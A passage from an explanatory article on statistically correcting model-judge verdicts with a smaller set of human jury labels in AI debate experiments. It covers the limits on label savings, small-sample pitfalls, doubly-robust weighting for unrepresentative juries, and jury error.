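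### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels correction can save when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. In the simplest case, a system answers yes-or-no questions and the judge marks each answer by comparing it with the judge's own answer. The marks are then right exactly as often as the judge's answers are. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the system's, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Correction can therefore at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers the judge marks.

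In a debate contest, the same condition holds when the model agrees with juries no more often than the favourite wins. The contest with the heavy favourite meets this condition, because the favourite won 94% of debates and the model agreed with the juries on only 92%. The even contest doesn't, because the model agreed with the juries on 81% of debates and A won only 51%. Even there, the correlation between the model's verdicts and the juries' limits the gain to a factor of about 1.6, however many model verdicts are collected.

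Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges in experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons. It stayed below two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On exam questions, letting the judge report probabilities instead of a single answer raised the gain, to slightly above two for one moderately weaker system. The models are now old, but the proof concerns the judge's ability relative to the system it judges, so greater capability alone doesn't exempt newer models.

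The limit is higher if judging is easier than the task. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system, Dorner and colleagues put the maximum gain at a factor of four instead of two. Debate is meant to make judging easier than debating, so it may suit a model judge better than most tasks do. A laboratory can check this by measuring $\rho^2$ on its own debates.

### Small samples and unrepresentative juries

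The correction becomes unreliable when there are few human verdicts. The laboratory has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from the same small sample, and Arawjo cites research in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few labels. Correction by sensitivity and specificity is even less reliable, because a chance error can bring its denominator close to zero. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it was still noticeably biased with about 20 human labels.

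Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If the model and the juries agreed on all 30 debates in a sample, the estimated shift and its estimated standard error would both be zero, as if the model always matched the juries. But a model that disagreed with juries on 5% of debates would still agree on all 30 about one time in five. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them. This widens the interval but leaves the estimated shift at zero.

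The jurors may also be unrepresentative of the people whose opinion matters, even when the debates are drawn at random. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) address human samples whose raters or system outputs differ from those in real use. They have a model rate outputs while playing people with particular social and demographic characteristics, then train a second model to predict real human ratings from these simulated ones. They combine its predictions with weights that make the human sample resemble the target population.

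Double robustness is useful here because nobody set the chance that a given kind of person would take part, which makes the weights uncertain. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. But both can fail, and weights can't represent a group with no members in the sample. Guerdan and colleagues analyzed the method theoretically and tested it in simulations that varied the quality of the imitations and the bias in the human sample.

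### When the juries are wrong

All these corrections estimate what juries would decide, including their mistakes. In the earlier example of a perfect model and error-prone juries, the correction would change the correct figure of 70% to the juries' 64%, and a larger subsample would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong figure.

When debates have answers that someone can look up, the laboratory can check a random sample of them and use those answers to correct the model's results, with the same formulas as before. It can correct a jury's results in the same way, since Dorner and colleagues' findings apply to any inexpensive evaluator, including crowdworkers whose labels are corrected with a smaller set of expert labels.
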